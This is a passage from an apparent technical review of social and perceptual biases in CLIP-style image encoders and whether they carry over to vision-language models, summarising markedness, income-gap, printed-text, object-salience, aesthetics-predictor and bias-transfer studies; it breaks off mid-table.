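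Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP had learned this habit. They used 86,744 FairFace portraits and the small CLIP model that most people were downloading at the time. They used CLIP to measure each portrait's similarity to "a photo of a person" and to seven labels that named a race or ethnicity, such as "a photo of a Black person". If the plain label scored highest, they counted the face as unmarked. They did the same with labels for gender and age.

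CLIP left race unmarked for 47.9% of white faces, under 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and 5% or less of faces in each of the other five groups. It left gender unmarked for 26.7% of male faces and 15.2% of female faces, and age unmarked for 57.9% of people in their thirties but 6.7% of people over 70. Some combinations of race, gender and age widened the difference. Among people in their fifties, CLIP left age unmarked for 60.8% of white men and 20.2% of Black women.

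Hausladen and Knott repeated the racial test on three sets of faces. CLIP assigned the plain label to 51%, 54% and 33% of the white faces. In FairFace and one other set, the rate was much lower for the other groups. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) blended Black and white faces in small steps and found that the closer an image was to the label "White", the closer it tended to be to "person".

Omission alone would never make an ideal encoder prefer "person" to "white person" for a white face. Suppose half the people in a dataset are white, and captions say "white person" rarely but only about them. That phrase then occurs with white people twice as often as chance, however rare it is. The word "person" could at most match that ratio, and only if captions named the race of everyone else. But a real encoder learns from limited examples, and "white" in a caption often describes a wall or a shirt,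 so the phrase "a white person" may have a poor text vector. This would also explain why LAION-trained models failed to reproduce people's judgements of which faces look white.

If the text vector causes the effect, a VLM that discards the text encoder would not inherit it. Wolfe and Caliskan have some evidence that the image encoder also contributes. Using images alone, they found that photos of white people resemble one another less (an average similarity of 0.573) than photos of Indian people (0.626). They take this to mean that CLIP gives less weight to race when the person is white. The difference could also arise because the photos of white people vary more in lighting, pose or background.

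All the markedness studies above tested OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model. Follow-up work has mostly moved to image generators. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which examines generators from Google and OpenAI, cites an earlier finding that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men. That finding shows a similar default in a finished product, but generating a picture of a person is a different task from encoding a photo.

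### Poor homes and unfamiliar places

Some scenes are missing from web data, and others have captions in languages that the developers filtered out. Researchers study this gap with Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photos of household items from 63 countries, labelled with each home's monthly income.

In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) divided the photos into four income groups and had CLIP search for each item. If the collection held 100 photos of toilets, they took the 100 photos closest to "toilet" and checked which showed toilets. CLIP missed 86.5% of the photos from the poorest group. For toilet paper, it found 86.5% of the photos from the richest group and 7.3% from the poorest.

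Some of this gap would remain even with a perfect encoder. The "toilet paper" in poor homes was sometimes grass, leaves or newspaper, and a person shown a photo of grass would not call it toilet paper. Nwatu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP could hardly succeed on such examples. But the same trend appeared in 137 of the 199 topics with photos from all four groups, so a few unusual items cannot explain the trend.

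The gap may also feed back into training data. The average similarity between a photo and its label was 0.233 for the poorest homes and 0.256 for the richest. LAION's filter required at least 0.28 for English captions. Real captions would score differently from these short labels, but a fixed cut-off would tend to remove more photos of poor homes than of rich ones.

*No Filter* offers better evidence about the cause because it compares SigLIP models trained on different selections of the same web data. Models trained only on English captions recognised 29.9% of items in homes with incomes below $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest group. Training on captions from all languages, translated into English, reduced the gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points, so the English filter explains about a sixth of the original gap.

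The same change raised accuracy on landmarks from around the world from 43.8% to 49.5%. An English-only model had mistaken the Milad Tower in Iran for Canada's CN Tower. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess where a photo came from, using only the image encoder's output, and it did significantly worse with the English-only encoders. At least part of the loss is therefore in the image encoder, which is the component VLMs keep.

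Captions are only part of the explanation. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy on Dollar Street drops by 25.7% from high to low incomes. Most of the other models in that comparison had learned from ImageNet's category labels, and they showed similar drops. Many image collections contain few photos of poor homes, whether the images come with captions or labels.

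### Signs of distress and consent

Leaving the boy close to tears out of the tea photo's caption is more troubling than leaving out the number of mugs. If captions seldom mention distress, an encoder might represent it weakly, and an agent might overlook someone who needs help. The experiments on digits and household objects make this plausible but did not test it.

Cai and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They searched LAION-400M captions for 146 concepts in 15 groups and tested two OpenCLIP models on Flickr photos of each concept. A typical colour appeared in 2.16% of captions and a typical object in 1.63%. Words for emotions and character traits were much less common, and both models were worse at distinguishing these concepts than at distinguishing animals or objects. They point out that this comparison cannot separate the effect of captions from the difficulty of the task.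 Facial expressions can be ambiguous even to people, who rarely have trouble recognising an animal such as a giraffe.

Encoders do pick up some signs of emotion. The LAION-trained models that agreed with people about which faces looked happy had learned to recognise a smile. Captions may well mention smiles more often than unease.

*MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) reports the nearest direct test of moral content. The researchers used photos that 2,716 people had rated on five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each photo, they ranked the others by similarity and checked whether those with a shared moral label came first. CLIP scored 42.1, where a perfect ranking would score 100. Further training with moral labels in the loss raised this to 71.7, while similar training on the same images and captions without the labels left it at about 42. When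 the researchers searched with a black-and-white photo of a handshake, ordinary CLIP returned other black-and-white photos, while the retrained version returned scenes of companionship and cooperation.

This shows that moral content has little effect on which photos CLIP treats as similar, but CLIP may still represent that content. Condez and colleagues built a moral classifier from CLIP's image encoder, retraining only its last layer and adding a small output for each theme. On care, which includes suffering, the classifier's agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.45 on Cohen's kappa. On authority it was 0.02, close to chance. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) had earlier used some of the same rated photos to steer CLIP towards detecting morally objectionable images. The encoder's output therefore seems to contain at least some signs of suffering,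 though they are not prominent.

Condez and colleagues also ran their classifier on 10 million LAION images and found that morally charged ones were rare and mostly benign. An encoder's training data may therefore contain few images of distress, as well as few captions that name it.

No published experiment appears to have added or removed mentions of distress in captions and then measured how well the encoder detects it. The same is true of consent, which would be harder to study because a photo of a consensual embrace can look identical to a photo of a nonconsensual one. Even complete captions could therefore teach an encoder only the outward signs of consent.

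## What the encoder treats as prominent

Captions leave out much of what an image shows, but they often repeat the words printed in it. An encoder trained on such captions treats those words as prominent. Encoders also favour large objects, though captions are probably not the main reason.

### Captions that repeat printed words

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) ran a text-recognition program on nearly 2 billion LAION-2B images and compared the words it found with the captions. The program found text in 54.6% of the images. About 60% of those images, or a third of the whole dataset, had a caption that repeated at least one of the words. (The study's introduction puts the share above 90%, but its table contradicts this.) The images with the most text included posters, book covers, advertisements and slides.

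The researchers measured how much printed words contribute to a CLIP score by painting over them and scoring each image against its unchanged caption. As a control, they painted over areas shaped like the text in other images. The table gives average scores from OpenAI's CLIP.

| Images | Average score |
|---|---|
| No text | 0.322 |
| Text left in place | 0.336 |
| All text painted over | 0.297 |
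| Control for all text | 0.326 |
| Only words shared with the caption painted over | 0.299 |
| Control for shared words | 0.334 |

Removing the shared words lowered the score by 0.035 compared with the control. That is a large drop, given that many LAION pairs score only just above the filter's cut-off. Many of them probably passed only because of their printed words. The filter also inflates the measured drop, since pairs with matching text were more likely to pass and enter the study. In CC12M, a dataset built without CLIP, printed words made up 6% of caption words, compared with 15% in LAION-2B.

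Lin and colleagues then trained small encoders on different selections of 3 million LAION pairs and tested them on ImageNet. Accuracy was low throughout because 3 million pairs is very little data for CLIP.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 13.1% |
| No text in the image | 16.2% |
| Text in the image, none of it in the caption | 13.2% |
| At least 30% of caption words printed in the image | 2.9% |
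| All caption words printed in the image | 1.3% |

Printed text in an image did little harm when the caption described something other than that text. The encoders failed when they could match an image to its caption by recognising the printed words alone. They also became better at matching pictures of words to the words themselves.

Image-caption pairs with high CLIP scores could still be poor training data. In one selection, removing the text from the images lowered each pair's score by at least 0.3. These pairs' original scores averaged 0.376, far above the cut-off, yet the encoder trained on them reached only 0.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose scores rose when the text was removed had a lower average score, 0.319, but produced an encoder with 12.3% accuracy.

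Recognising words is also useful, especially for an agent that has to read labels or screens. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, on image-caption pairs whose images contain printed text. Compared with training on randomly selected pairs, this raised its accuracy from 15.4% to 19.1% on questions that require reading, but lowered it from 71.1% to 68.9% on general questions about images.

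### Brand names, logos and watermarks

Training on shop images encourages an encoder to recognise words, because sellers put the same names in the picture and the caption. Suppose a batch contains several photos of red kettles, and one kettle has the invented brand name "Marlowe" on its side. If "Marlowe" is also in its caption, the name identifies the right caption better than the colour or shape.

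The formula for the ideal score gives an idea of how large the reward can be if we treat each word as its own caption. Suppose one caption in 100,000 contains "Marlowe", but half the captions of photos showing the name do. The word is then 50,000 times as common in those photos' captions as in all captions, and the natural logarithm of 50,000 is 10.8. If "red" appears in 2% of all captions and 20% of captions for red kettles, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm is 2.3. A real encoder cannot reproduce such extreme differences. Lin and colleagues found that CLIP matched rare printed words only slightly better than common ones.

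A stock-photo agency's watermark has the same effect if the caption names the agency. Alt-text generated from slides, like SlidePlayer's, naturally repeats the words printed on them.

Responding to a logo can be useful, since a buyer may be looking for it, but an encoder that has learned to rely on printed words also responds to irrelevant ones. Lin and colleagues give the example of a bag printed with "EMILY", where the name shifts the encoder's output away from what the caption describes. People can also exploit this tendency to mislead models.

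### Printed words in later encoders

Later encoders still show the effect, to varying degrees. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku et al., 2025) tested 99 encoders on photos of everyday objects, with and without an unrelated word in view. The encoders had to choose between the object's name and the word. Their accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower when the word was visible. SigLIP encoders did better than CLIP encoders trained on the same data (76% correct versus 69%). The number of parameters made no noticeable difference.

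The training data affected how often encoders chose the object. Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders with the same architecture trained on different selections from CommonPool. The encoder trained on unfiltered data chose the object 88.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the one trained on pairs with high CLIP scores. Encoders trained on data filtered for captions or images related to ImageNet categories chose it 91–92% of the time. This is good evidence that a CLIP filter passes the tendency on to the next encoder.

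But the filter is not the only source. Lin and colleagues measured the similarity between plain pictures of words and the words themselves. For an encoder trained on a large unfiltered collection, it averaged 0.338, between OpenAI's CLIP at 0.317 and OpenCLIP at 0.368. An encoder trained on 107 million LAION pairs without detected text scored only 0.163.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found that misleading words in images reduced the accuracy of five OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION-2B. The encoders classified 81.5% of ordinary photos correctly on average, but only 46–58% of the images in four collections with misleading words. Much of this effect came from certain attention heads, which are units that work in parallel within a layer and combine information from different patches of the image. Damping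 these heads in the last fifth of the layers raised accuracy on the misleading images to 70–82% and lowered it on ordinary photos by about one percentage point. Recognising words and recognising objects therefore seem to depend on partly separate components.

The evidence from complete VLMs is less clear. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar correction to the encoders of several VLMs substantially improved their answers about images with irrelevant text. But when Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one less affected by printed words, they saw no clear improvement. The size of the language model also mattered. In two LLaVA models with the same encoder, an unrelated word lowered the 13-billion-parameter version's score by 41 points and the 34-billion-parameter version's by only 14.

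### Large objects and crowded scenes

In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tested whether an object's size affects how prominent it is to an encoder. They used 3D software to make images of two to five everyday objects with controlled sizes. For images with one large object and three small ones, they used each encoder to find the most similar picture of a single object. That picture showed the large object 65% of the time with OpenAI's CLIP, 78% with SigLIP and 85% with a CLIP model trained on LAION, compared with the 25% expected if size made no difference.

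In real photos from COCO, the figures for the same three encoders were only 37–43%. The largest object still had an advantage, but size matters less in ordinary scenes than the results from computer-generated images suggest.

A simple model shows how this advantage could arise. Suppose the encoder's single image vector is the average of its patch vectors, and the vectors of different objects are at right angles. If object $i$ covers $n_i$ patches, the cosine similarity between the image and a picture of that object alone is

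$$\cos_i=\frac{n_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j n_j^2}}$$

If an encoder simply averaged its patches, an image with one object covering 300 patches and three covering 50 each would have a similarity of 0.96 to the large object and 0.16 to each small one. CLIP weights patches by attention instead, but Abbasi and colleagues found that large objects also receive more of that attention. They saw the same preference in other encoders that divide images into patches, so captions cannot be its only cause.

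The model also predicts that every object loses prominence in a crowded scene. With four objects of equal size, each has a similarity of 0.5, and with nine, each has 0.33. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports this pattern in CLIP. When an image contained more than six to eight objects, it was about as similar to any one object's name as random noise was.

The encoder does keep some information about the objects, however. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes simple classifiers trained to identify the attributes of particular objects from CLIP's image vector. Their accuracy was about 0.9 with two objects and fell to about 0.6 with many, which is still well above chance.

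Captions may strengthen an encoder's preference for the main object because they usually name it and often omit the rest. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) makes this argument with a photo of a person on a motorcycle. A map of the image areas that CLIP used for "motorcycle" wrongly included the rider, while the map for "person" barely picked out anyone. One photo cannot show whether the captions or the architecture caused this.

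These tests mostly concern CLIP's single image vector. In a VLM, a small object usually still has its own visual tokens, so it may be at less of a disadvantage.

### The first object in a caption

CLIP's text encoder similarly favours the object a caption names first. Abbasi and colleagues wrote captions that listed four objects and found the most similar single-object caption for each. That caption named the first object 50% of the time with OpenAI's CLIP and 64% with the LAION model, and the fourth object 7% and 4% of the time. Two text encoders trained without images did not favour the first object over the last, which suggests that training with images contributes to the preference.

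Abbasi and colleagues propose that the text encoder's preference for early words comes from the size of objects. In a sample of 200,000 LAION image-caption pairs, captions usually mentioned the largest object early. A text encoder trained to match images dominated by large objects might therefore learn to give early words more weight. The preference grew as a CLIP model trained on more data, from 2 billion samples to 10 billion. This growth fits the explanation but does not rule out others, such as captions beginning with their most informative words.

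The order in which captions name objects can determine whether CLIP chooses the correct one. Researchers paired each correct caption with a false one that named an object absent from the image. On COCO photos, OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 63.5% of the time when the correct caption began with the largest object and the false one began with the absent object. When those objects came last, accuracy fell to 26.4%, so CLIP usually chose the false caption. SigLIP's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 39.5%.

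*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) found that SigLIP 2 has the same weakness. Swapping the first two sentences of detailed captions lowered its accuracy at matching images to captions by 8.5 points, the largest drop among four encoders. The first sentence usually summarised the image, so its content may matter as well as its position. But adding "This is a photo." before the captions, which changed only the position of the information, also made all four encoders less accurate. The paper attributes the weakness to training on short captions about salient objects.

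This sensitivity to word order matters less for VLMs, which usually discard the text encoder, than for image search and for image generators that use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts.

### The LAION aesthetics predictor

Developers can also build a preference on top of CLIP. The LAION aesthetics predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's vector for an image and predicts how highly people would rate the image from 1 to 10. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind it to three collections:

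| Images | Number | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|
| Photos from a photography contest site | 255,530 | Users of the English-language site |
| AI-generated images | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| Images from LAION-5B, collected to improve scores for images with text | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Contest photos averaged about 210 ratings each, while most of the other images had only one. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings for the AI-generated images. Buschek and Thorp looked up the contest site's 50 most active reviewers and found that 95% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Canada or Europe.

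The ratings also measured different things. Contest users judged how well a photo suited a theme, and photos on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor treats these scores as general ratings of beauty. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the network's design by looking at its results and weighted the three collections by personal taste. The predictor also reflects thousands of contest ratings, whose influence Taylor and colleagues understate when they write that it reflects the taste of one man.

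LAION used the predictor to select images with English captions from LAION-5B. About 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. The earliest versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on this selection, and Midjourney, another image generator, used images scoring at least 5 to refine its output. Researchers also use the predictor to score generated images. A generator can therefore be trained on images that the predictor scores highly and then score well for producing similar ones.

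Taylor and colleagues found that images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to score at least 6.5, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. This could partly reflect the kinds of photos these words accompany, such as professional portraits. They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, and none of those came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Those departments hold many three-dimensional objects, and the predictor generally gave higher scores to realistic flat pictures, which could also explain the result. But medium cannot explain the differences among paintings. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Picasso.

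The predictor affects image generators more directly than agents because developers use it to help choose training data for generators and to judge them. It runs on CLIP's output without changing CLIP's weights, so an agent using the same encoder does not acquire its ratings. CLIP's vectors contain enough information to partly predict the ratings, but that does not mean a language model would use that information to judge product photos. Aesthetic scores can still influence an encoder through its training data. Lin and colleagues, for example, used an aesthetic score to help select the images for their text-free CLIP model.

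## Whether the encoder's stereotypes reach the full model

An image search ranks photos by the encoder's similarity scores, so a stereotype in those scores affects the results directly. In a VLM, the encoder's output passes through a connector and a language model, which could weaken the stereotype or add others. Researchers call it bias transfer when an encoder's bias passes to a model built on it.

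### Searching with the encoder alone

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) used BLIP-2 and two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP to test whether bias measured inside an encoder predicts bias in its search results.

One test used 6,000 face photos, 1,000 for each of six groups: Asian, Black and white men and women. Many were blends of photos from the Chicago Face Database, whose participants had stated their own race and gender. For each photo, the researchers

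1. compared its similarity to 25 very pleasant words with its similarity to 25 very unpleasant ones,
2. had the encoder pick the 500 closest of about 20,000 words, and averaged how pleasant people had rated those words,
3. and then calculated the rank correlation between the two scores across the 1,000 photos of each group.

Three more tests used the same procedure with other queries and results. The table gives the average correlation for each test.

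| Query | What the encoder ranked | Search outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photo | Words | Pleasantness of the words | 0.81 |
| Label such as "Black Woman" | Everyday photos | Pleasantness of the photos | 0.78 |
| Everyday photo | Group labels | Share naming a given group | 0.91 |
| Word | Face photos | Share showing a given group | 0.78 |

The study's main figure is an average of 0.83 across 114 analyses, but 42 of these were controls that did not involve stereotypes, such as testing whether pleasant photos retrieve pleasant words.

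High correlations are unsurprising because both scores come from the same similarities. A photo close to 25 pleasant words will usually be close to other pleasant words too. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not automatic, since it varied between groups. When BLIP-2 searched everyday photos for a group label, the correlation was 0.86 for white women but 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. The tests are therefore a useful check that an association measured with 50 words usually extends to a much larger search.

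The correlations do not show how biased the searches were, because they compare photos or labels within one group and could be just as high for a group with no bias on average. The group averages are more informative. On a standardised scale that combines photos and written labels, Black women scored −1.43 and Black men −1.31, the closest to unpleasant content. White men and women scored about 0.45 and Asian women 1.21. The earlier comparison of 131 CLIP models found the opposite racial pattern, on average, when it compared pictures with words, so the direction of a racial bias can evidently depend on the encoder and the test material.

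Ghate and colleagues also conclude that larger models pass on more bias. For photos of white women, the correlation was 0.78 with the smaller CLIP and 0.88 with the larger one. But the correlation also rose in a control test, so the larger model may simply rank words more consistently. And two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend.

These results apply to photo libraries and agents that call an image search, but they do not cover VLMs, where a language model produces the answer.

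### Ten encoders attached to one language model

The strongest evidence against bias transfer comes from Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*. They started with 29 OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION data and chose ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They attached each to the same language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, through a two-layer connector.

The researchers froze the encoders and the language model and trained only the connectors, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on visual questions and instructions. Every connector had the same training data and settings, so any consistent difference between the finished VLMs should come from the encoders.

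For the encoders, the researchers calculated MaxSkew and compared how often each encoder found the right caption for photos of different groups. For the VLMs, they compared answer accuracy and caption quality between groups and measured how strongly the answers and captions depended on gender or skin tone. Combining these measures gave 28 correlations between encoder bias and VLM bias.

None of the correlations between the encoders' bias and the VLMs' bias was statistically significant, and most were weak. The strongest, 0.61 (p = 0.06), was between the encoders' bias by ethnicity and the VLMs' bias by skin tone, which are related but different attributes. An encoder that did better on photos of lighter-skinned people did not reliably produce a VLM that did too.

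Ramos and colleagues suggest that the connectors make the encoders alike, because each connector has to translate into the vectors of the same language model. To test this, they measured how similar each model's vectors were for every pair of photos in a collection of 4,614. They then compared each model's list of more than 10 million similarities with the other models' lists. The average similarity of the lists was 0.940 for the original encoders and 0.994 after the connectors. They conclude that this convergence makes an encoder's bias "largely irrelevant" to the bias of the full model.

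This does not contradict the high correlations in the search experiments, because Ghate and colleagues compared photos within one encoder, while Ramos and colleagues compared one encoder with another.

### Why a shared stereotype would not show up

A rank correlation among ten models must exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it less than a third of the time. The 28 tests together are stronger evidence, because about eight should have been significant if every true correlation were 0.5. But all 28 used the same ten models, so they are far from independent.

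The bias scores are also unstable, which would weaken the correlations further. For all 29 encoders, the researchers compared gender bias on a whole photo collection with bias on groups of similar photos within it. The correlation was 0.59 for watermarked photos, but −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. The encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on photos with guitars. If an encoder's score on one set of photos barely predicts its score on another, it is unlikely to predict a language model's answers about a third set.

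A larger problem is that correlations only detect differences between models. Suppose encoder $i$ has a bias $B_i$ made up of a part $c$ that all ten encoders share and a part $u_i$ of its own. The VLM inherits a fraction $\beta$ of this bias, and unrelated variation $e_i$ is added:

$$B_i=c+u_i,\qquad D_i=\beta B_i+e_i$$

If $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of $u_i$ and $e_i$, the expected correlation between encoder bias $B_i$ and VLM bias $D_i$ is

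$$\rho=\frac{\beta\sigma_u}{\sqrt{\beta^2\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

The correlation does not depend on the shared part $c$. If $c$ is 1, $\sigma_u$ is 0.1, $\sigma_e$ is 0.2 and the VLMs inherit all of the bias, so that $\beta$ is 1, the correlation is only 0.45. With ten VLMs, the experiment would probably not have found a significant correlation, even though every model had inherited a large stereotype.

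All ten encoders learned from LAION data, so they plausibly share a stereotype. Encoders from different developers might differ more. Sarridis and colleagues compared 194 encoders, including three from the SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2 families with ImageNet accuracy between 83% and 85%. On the group of car pictures each handled worst, their accuracy was 86%, 74% and 31%. That test does not measure social stereotypes, but it shows how much encoders with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ. A transfer study that included such encoders would have a better chance of detecting an effect.

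The convergence does not show that the encoders' biases have disappeared either. If all ten connectors placed photos of women close to photos of kitchens, the models would be very similar and equally biased.

The 0.994 may also exaggerate how similar the models became. Ramos and colleagues appear to have compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is high whenever both lists contain only large positive numbers. Suppose one model gives three pairs of photos similarities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, while another gives them 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The models rank the pairs in opposite order, but the cosine similarity of their lists is 0.995. A rank correlation would avoid this problem.

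The choice of questions may also matter. Ordinary questions about photos, such as what someone is holding, usually have a visible answer. A stereotype can influence the model's answer more when the photo is ambiguous. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examines gender signals in such cases.

The experiment is good evidence that developers should not choose between similar encoders by their scores on a bias benchmark, but it does not show that a stereotype they all share is harmless.

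### Changing gender in the image and the text

Researchers can also study transfer by altering something inside a single model and seeing how its output changes. In causal mediation analysis, they first change an input, such as a person's gender, and measure the total effect on the output. They then apply the change to only one component to estimate how much of the effect passes through it.

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied this method to GLIP, an older model that finds objects in images from a list of category names. For each kind of object, they compared how often GLIP reported it when it was absent in photos of men and in photos of women, then added up the differences. The total was 1.434 on COCO photos. When they randomly split photos of a single gender into two halves, the totals were 0.278 for men and 0.359 for women, so chance does not explain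 most of the bias.

Masking the people in the photos reduced the total by 33%, and replacing "man" and "woman" in the text with "person" reduced it by 15%. On a second photo collection, the reductions were 13% and 6%, but random splits there gave about half of the original total, so those results are less certain.

The researchers also applied the masking to only the attention heads of the image encoder. This produced about 53% of the effect of masking the photo itself. In a separate test, they blended the encoder's output for each photo with its output for a face of the opposite gender. That reduced the bias on COCO by 22%, compared with 8% for a similar change to the text encoder, and hardly affected the accuracy of object detection.

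Weng and colleagues conclude that image features contribute most to the bias. This is well supported for GLIP, but the study's design limited how much the text could contribute. GLIP's text input is just a list of objects, and the researchers acknowledge that this simplicity probably influenced the result. A VLM receives full questions and has a much larger language model, which may add its own stereotypes. Masking removes the whole person, including clothes and posture, so gender alone does not explain its effect.

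### Changing gender only in the prompt

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with eight VLMs, including several versions of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They changed one word of the question while keeping the same photo. For a photo of a male guard, for example, they would ask whether it showed a male guard and then whether it showed a female guard.

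While a model processed the question with the wrong gender, the researchers partly replaced one layer's activations (its internal values) with those from the right-gender version. They measured how much this changed the model's preference for "yes" over "no".

On one photo collection, replacing a language layer in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 produced from 33% of the total effect in the first layer to 65% in the last. Replacing a vision layer produced about 35%. In the smaller InstructBLIP, replacing a language layer produced up to 50% of the total effect, and replacing a vision layer produced almost none. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the language layers are the most sensitive.

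The image encoders in these models process the photo without access to the question, so their activations should be identical whichever gender the question names, and replacing them should change nothing. The InstructBLIP figures fit this expectation but the LLaVA figures do not, so something other than the gender word probably produced the effect in LLaVA's vision layers. But when the questions to InstructBLIP left out the occupation, its vision layers became the most sensitive, which is equally hard to explain.

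It is also doubtful whether the experiment measures bias. If a photo shows a male guard, a model should be less likely to answer that it shows a female guard. A large effect of the gender word can therefore mean that the model recognises gender correctly. The total effect was about 40 times as large in InternVL3.5 as in the smaller LLaVA-1.5, but this does not mean that InternVL3.5 is 40 times as biased.

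Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the sensitive layers are good places to reduce bias. They weakened part of one layer at a time in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and recorded the change in the model's bias score, which started at 0.326. The table shows the results when they scaled the weights to 70% of their original values.

| Layer | Sensitivity | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|
| First language layer | 0.038 | 0.043 |
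| Middle language layer | 0.069 | 0.003 |
| Last language layer | 0.076 | 0.182 |
| First vision layer | 0.039 | 0.183 |
| Middle vision layer | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Last vision layer | 0.040 | 0.161 |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.33 between sensitivity and improvement. The correlation calculated from its table is about −0.18, but with only six layers, neither figure would be distinguishable from zero. Weakening the middle language layer, the second most sensitive, had almost no effect.

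Even the improvements are uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues define the bias score as the average probability of a "yes" to the wrong gender, yet count increases in the score as reductions in bias. They also warn that weakening a vision layer may just make the model worse at seeing. The experiment therefore doesn't reliably show developers which layer to change.

The two studies may disagree because of their designs. Weng and colleagues changed gender in both the image and the text, but gender could have little effect through GLIP's text input. Zhao and colleagues changed it only in the prompt, which the image encoder does not process. The studies also used different kinds of models, so their results do not show whether the encoder or the language model contributes more to bias in VLMs. A better comparison would vary the person's gender in otherwise identical photos, separately vary the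 gender word in the question, and use the same VLM for both.

### Gender signals and gender associations

To apply a gender stereotype to a photo, a VLM needs a signal of the person's gender and an association between that gender and some other attribute. The encoder may provide only the signal, while the association comes from the language model's training on text. Removing the signal from the encoder's output would then reduce the bias even if the encoder had no stereotypes.

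This complicates the results of An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. They altered only the image encoder's output in complete VLMs. To do this, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the vector from that list. They looked for numbers that were active for at least 90% of faces of one gender but not for the other. They set the most active of these to zero and mixed the reconstructed vector with the original in a ratio of 60 to 40.

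The researchers then asked LLaVA-1.5 about the skills, jobs and moods of people in face photos, such as whether a person could work under pressure. Before the change, the model's rate of "yes" answers differed significantly between men and women on 62% of the questions. The change reduced this share to 50% without lowering the model's score on a general test of visual ability. Using only the reconstructed vector reduced the share to 41%, but the general score fell by a fifth. In InternVL2, another VLM, the share fell by 40–50%.

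This is the most direct evidence that an encoder's output affects bias in a VLM, since the language model stayed the same. But in a control experiment on image search, zeroing the gender-related numbers reduced CLIP's gender skew from 0.188 to 0.139, while zeroing randomly chosen numbers reduced it to 0.141. Most of the reduction therefore came from reconstructing the vector, not from removing gender. Zeroing the numbers related to age and race had more specific effects. LLaVA had no similar control, so it is uncertain whether removing the gender signal made its answers more equal.

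In *ViD*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute the stereotypes to the language model instead. They give the example of a female guard whom a VLM describes as a man because the language model associates guards with men. Their method changes the model's attention so that the text draws more heavily on the visual tokens. On COCO photos, this raised LLaVA's score for naming the labelled gender from 0.67 to 0.998, excluding answers that mention no gender. But on another photo collection, the score for another model, Shikra, fell from 0.92 to 0.89.

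LLaVA's improvement suggests that its encoder had already captured the person's gender but the language model had not used this information well. Relying more on the image makes sense when the photo shows the answer, but a photo does not show whether someone is trustworthy. CLIP encoders have learned to associate some faces with trustworthiness, and giving the image more weight could increase that association's effect on the model's answers. The tests of ViD covered visible gender and objects, so they don't rule out this risk.

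### Retraining one part at a time

In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) tried to locate gender bias by retraining either the vision or the text part of a model while freezing the other. They tested CLIP and PaliGemma 2, a Google VLM with a SigLIP encoder. They trained on captioned photos of celebrities whose traits, such as smiling, glasses and apparent age, went against gender stereotypes.

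They then tested whether the models could identify the gender of people in photos related to various occupations. The photos showed either one person with an object or two people. Each cell gives the average accuracy for men and women, followed by the gap between them in percentage points.

| Retrained part | CLIP, one person | CLIP, two people | PaliGemma 2, one person | PaliGemma 2, two people |
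|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94%, 6 | 56%, 30 | 63%, 33 | 68%, 45 |
| Text | 94%, 5 | 57%, 17 | 99%, 1 | 75%, 7 |
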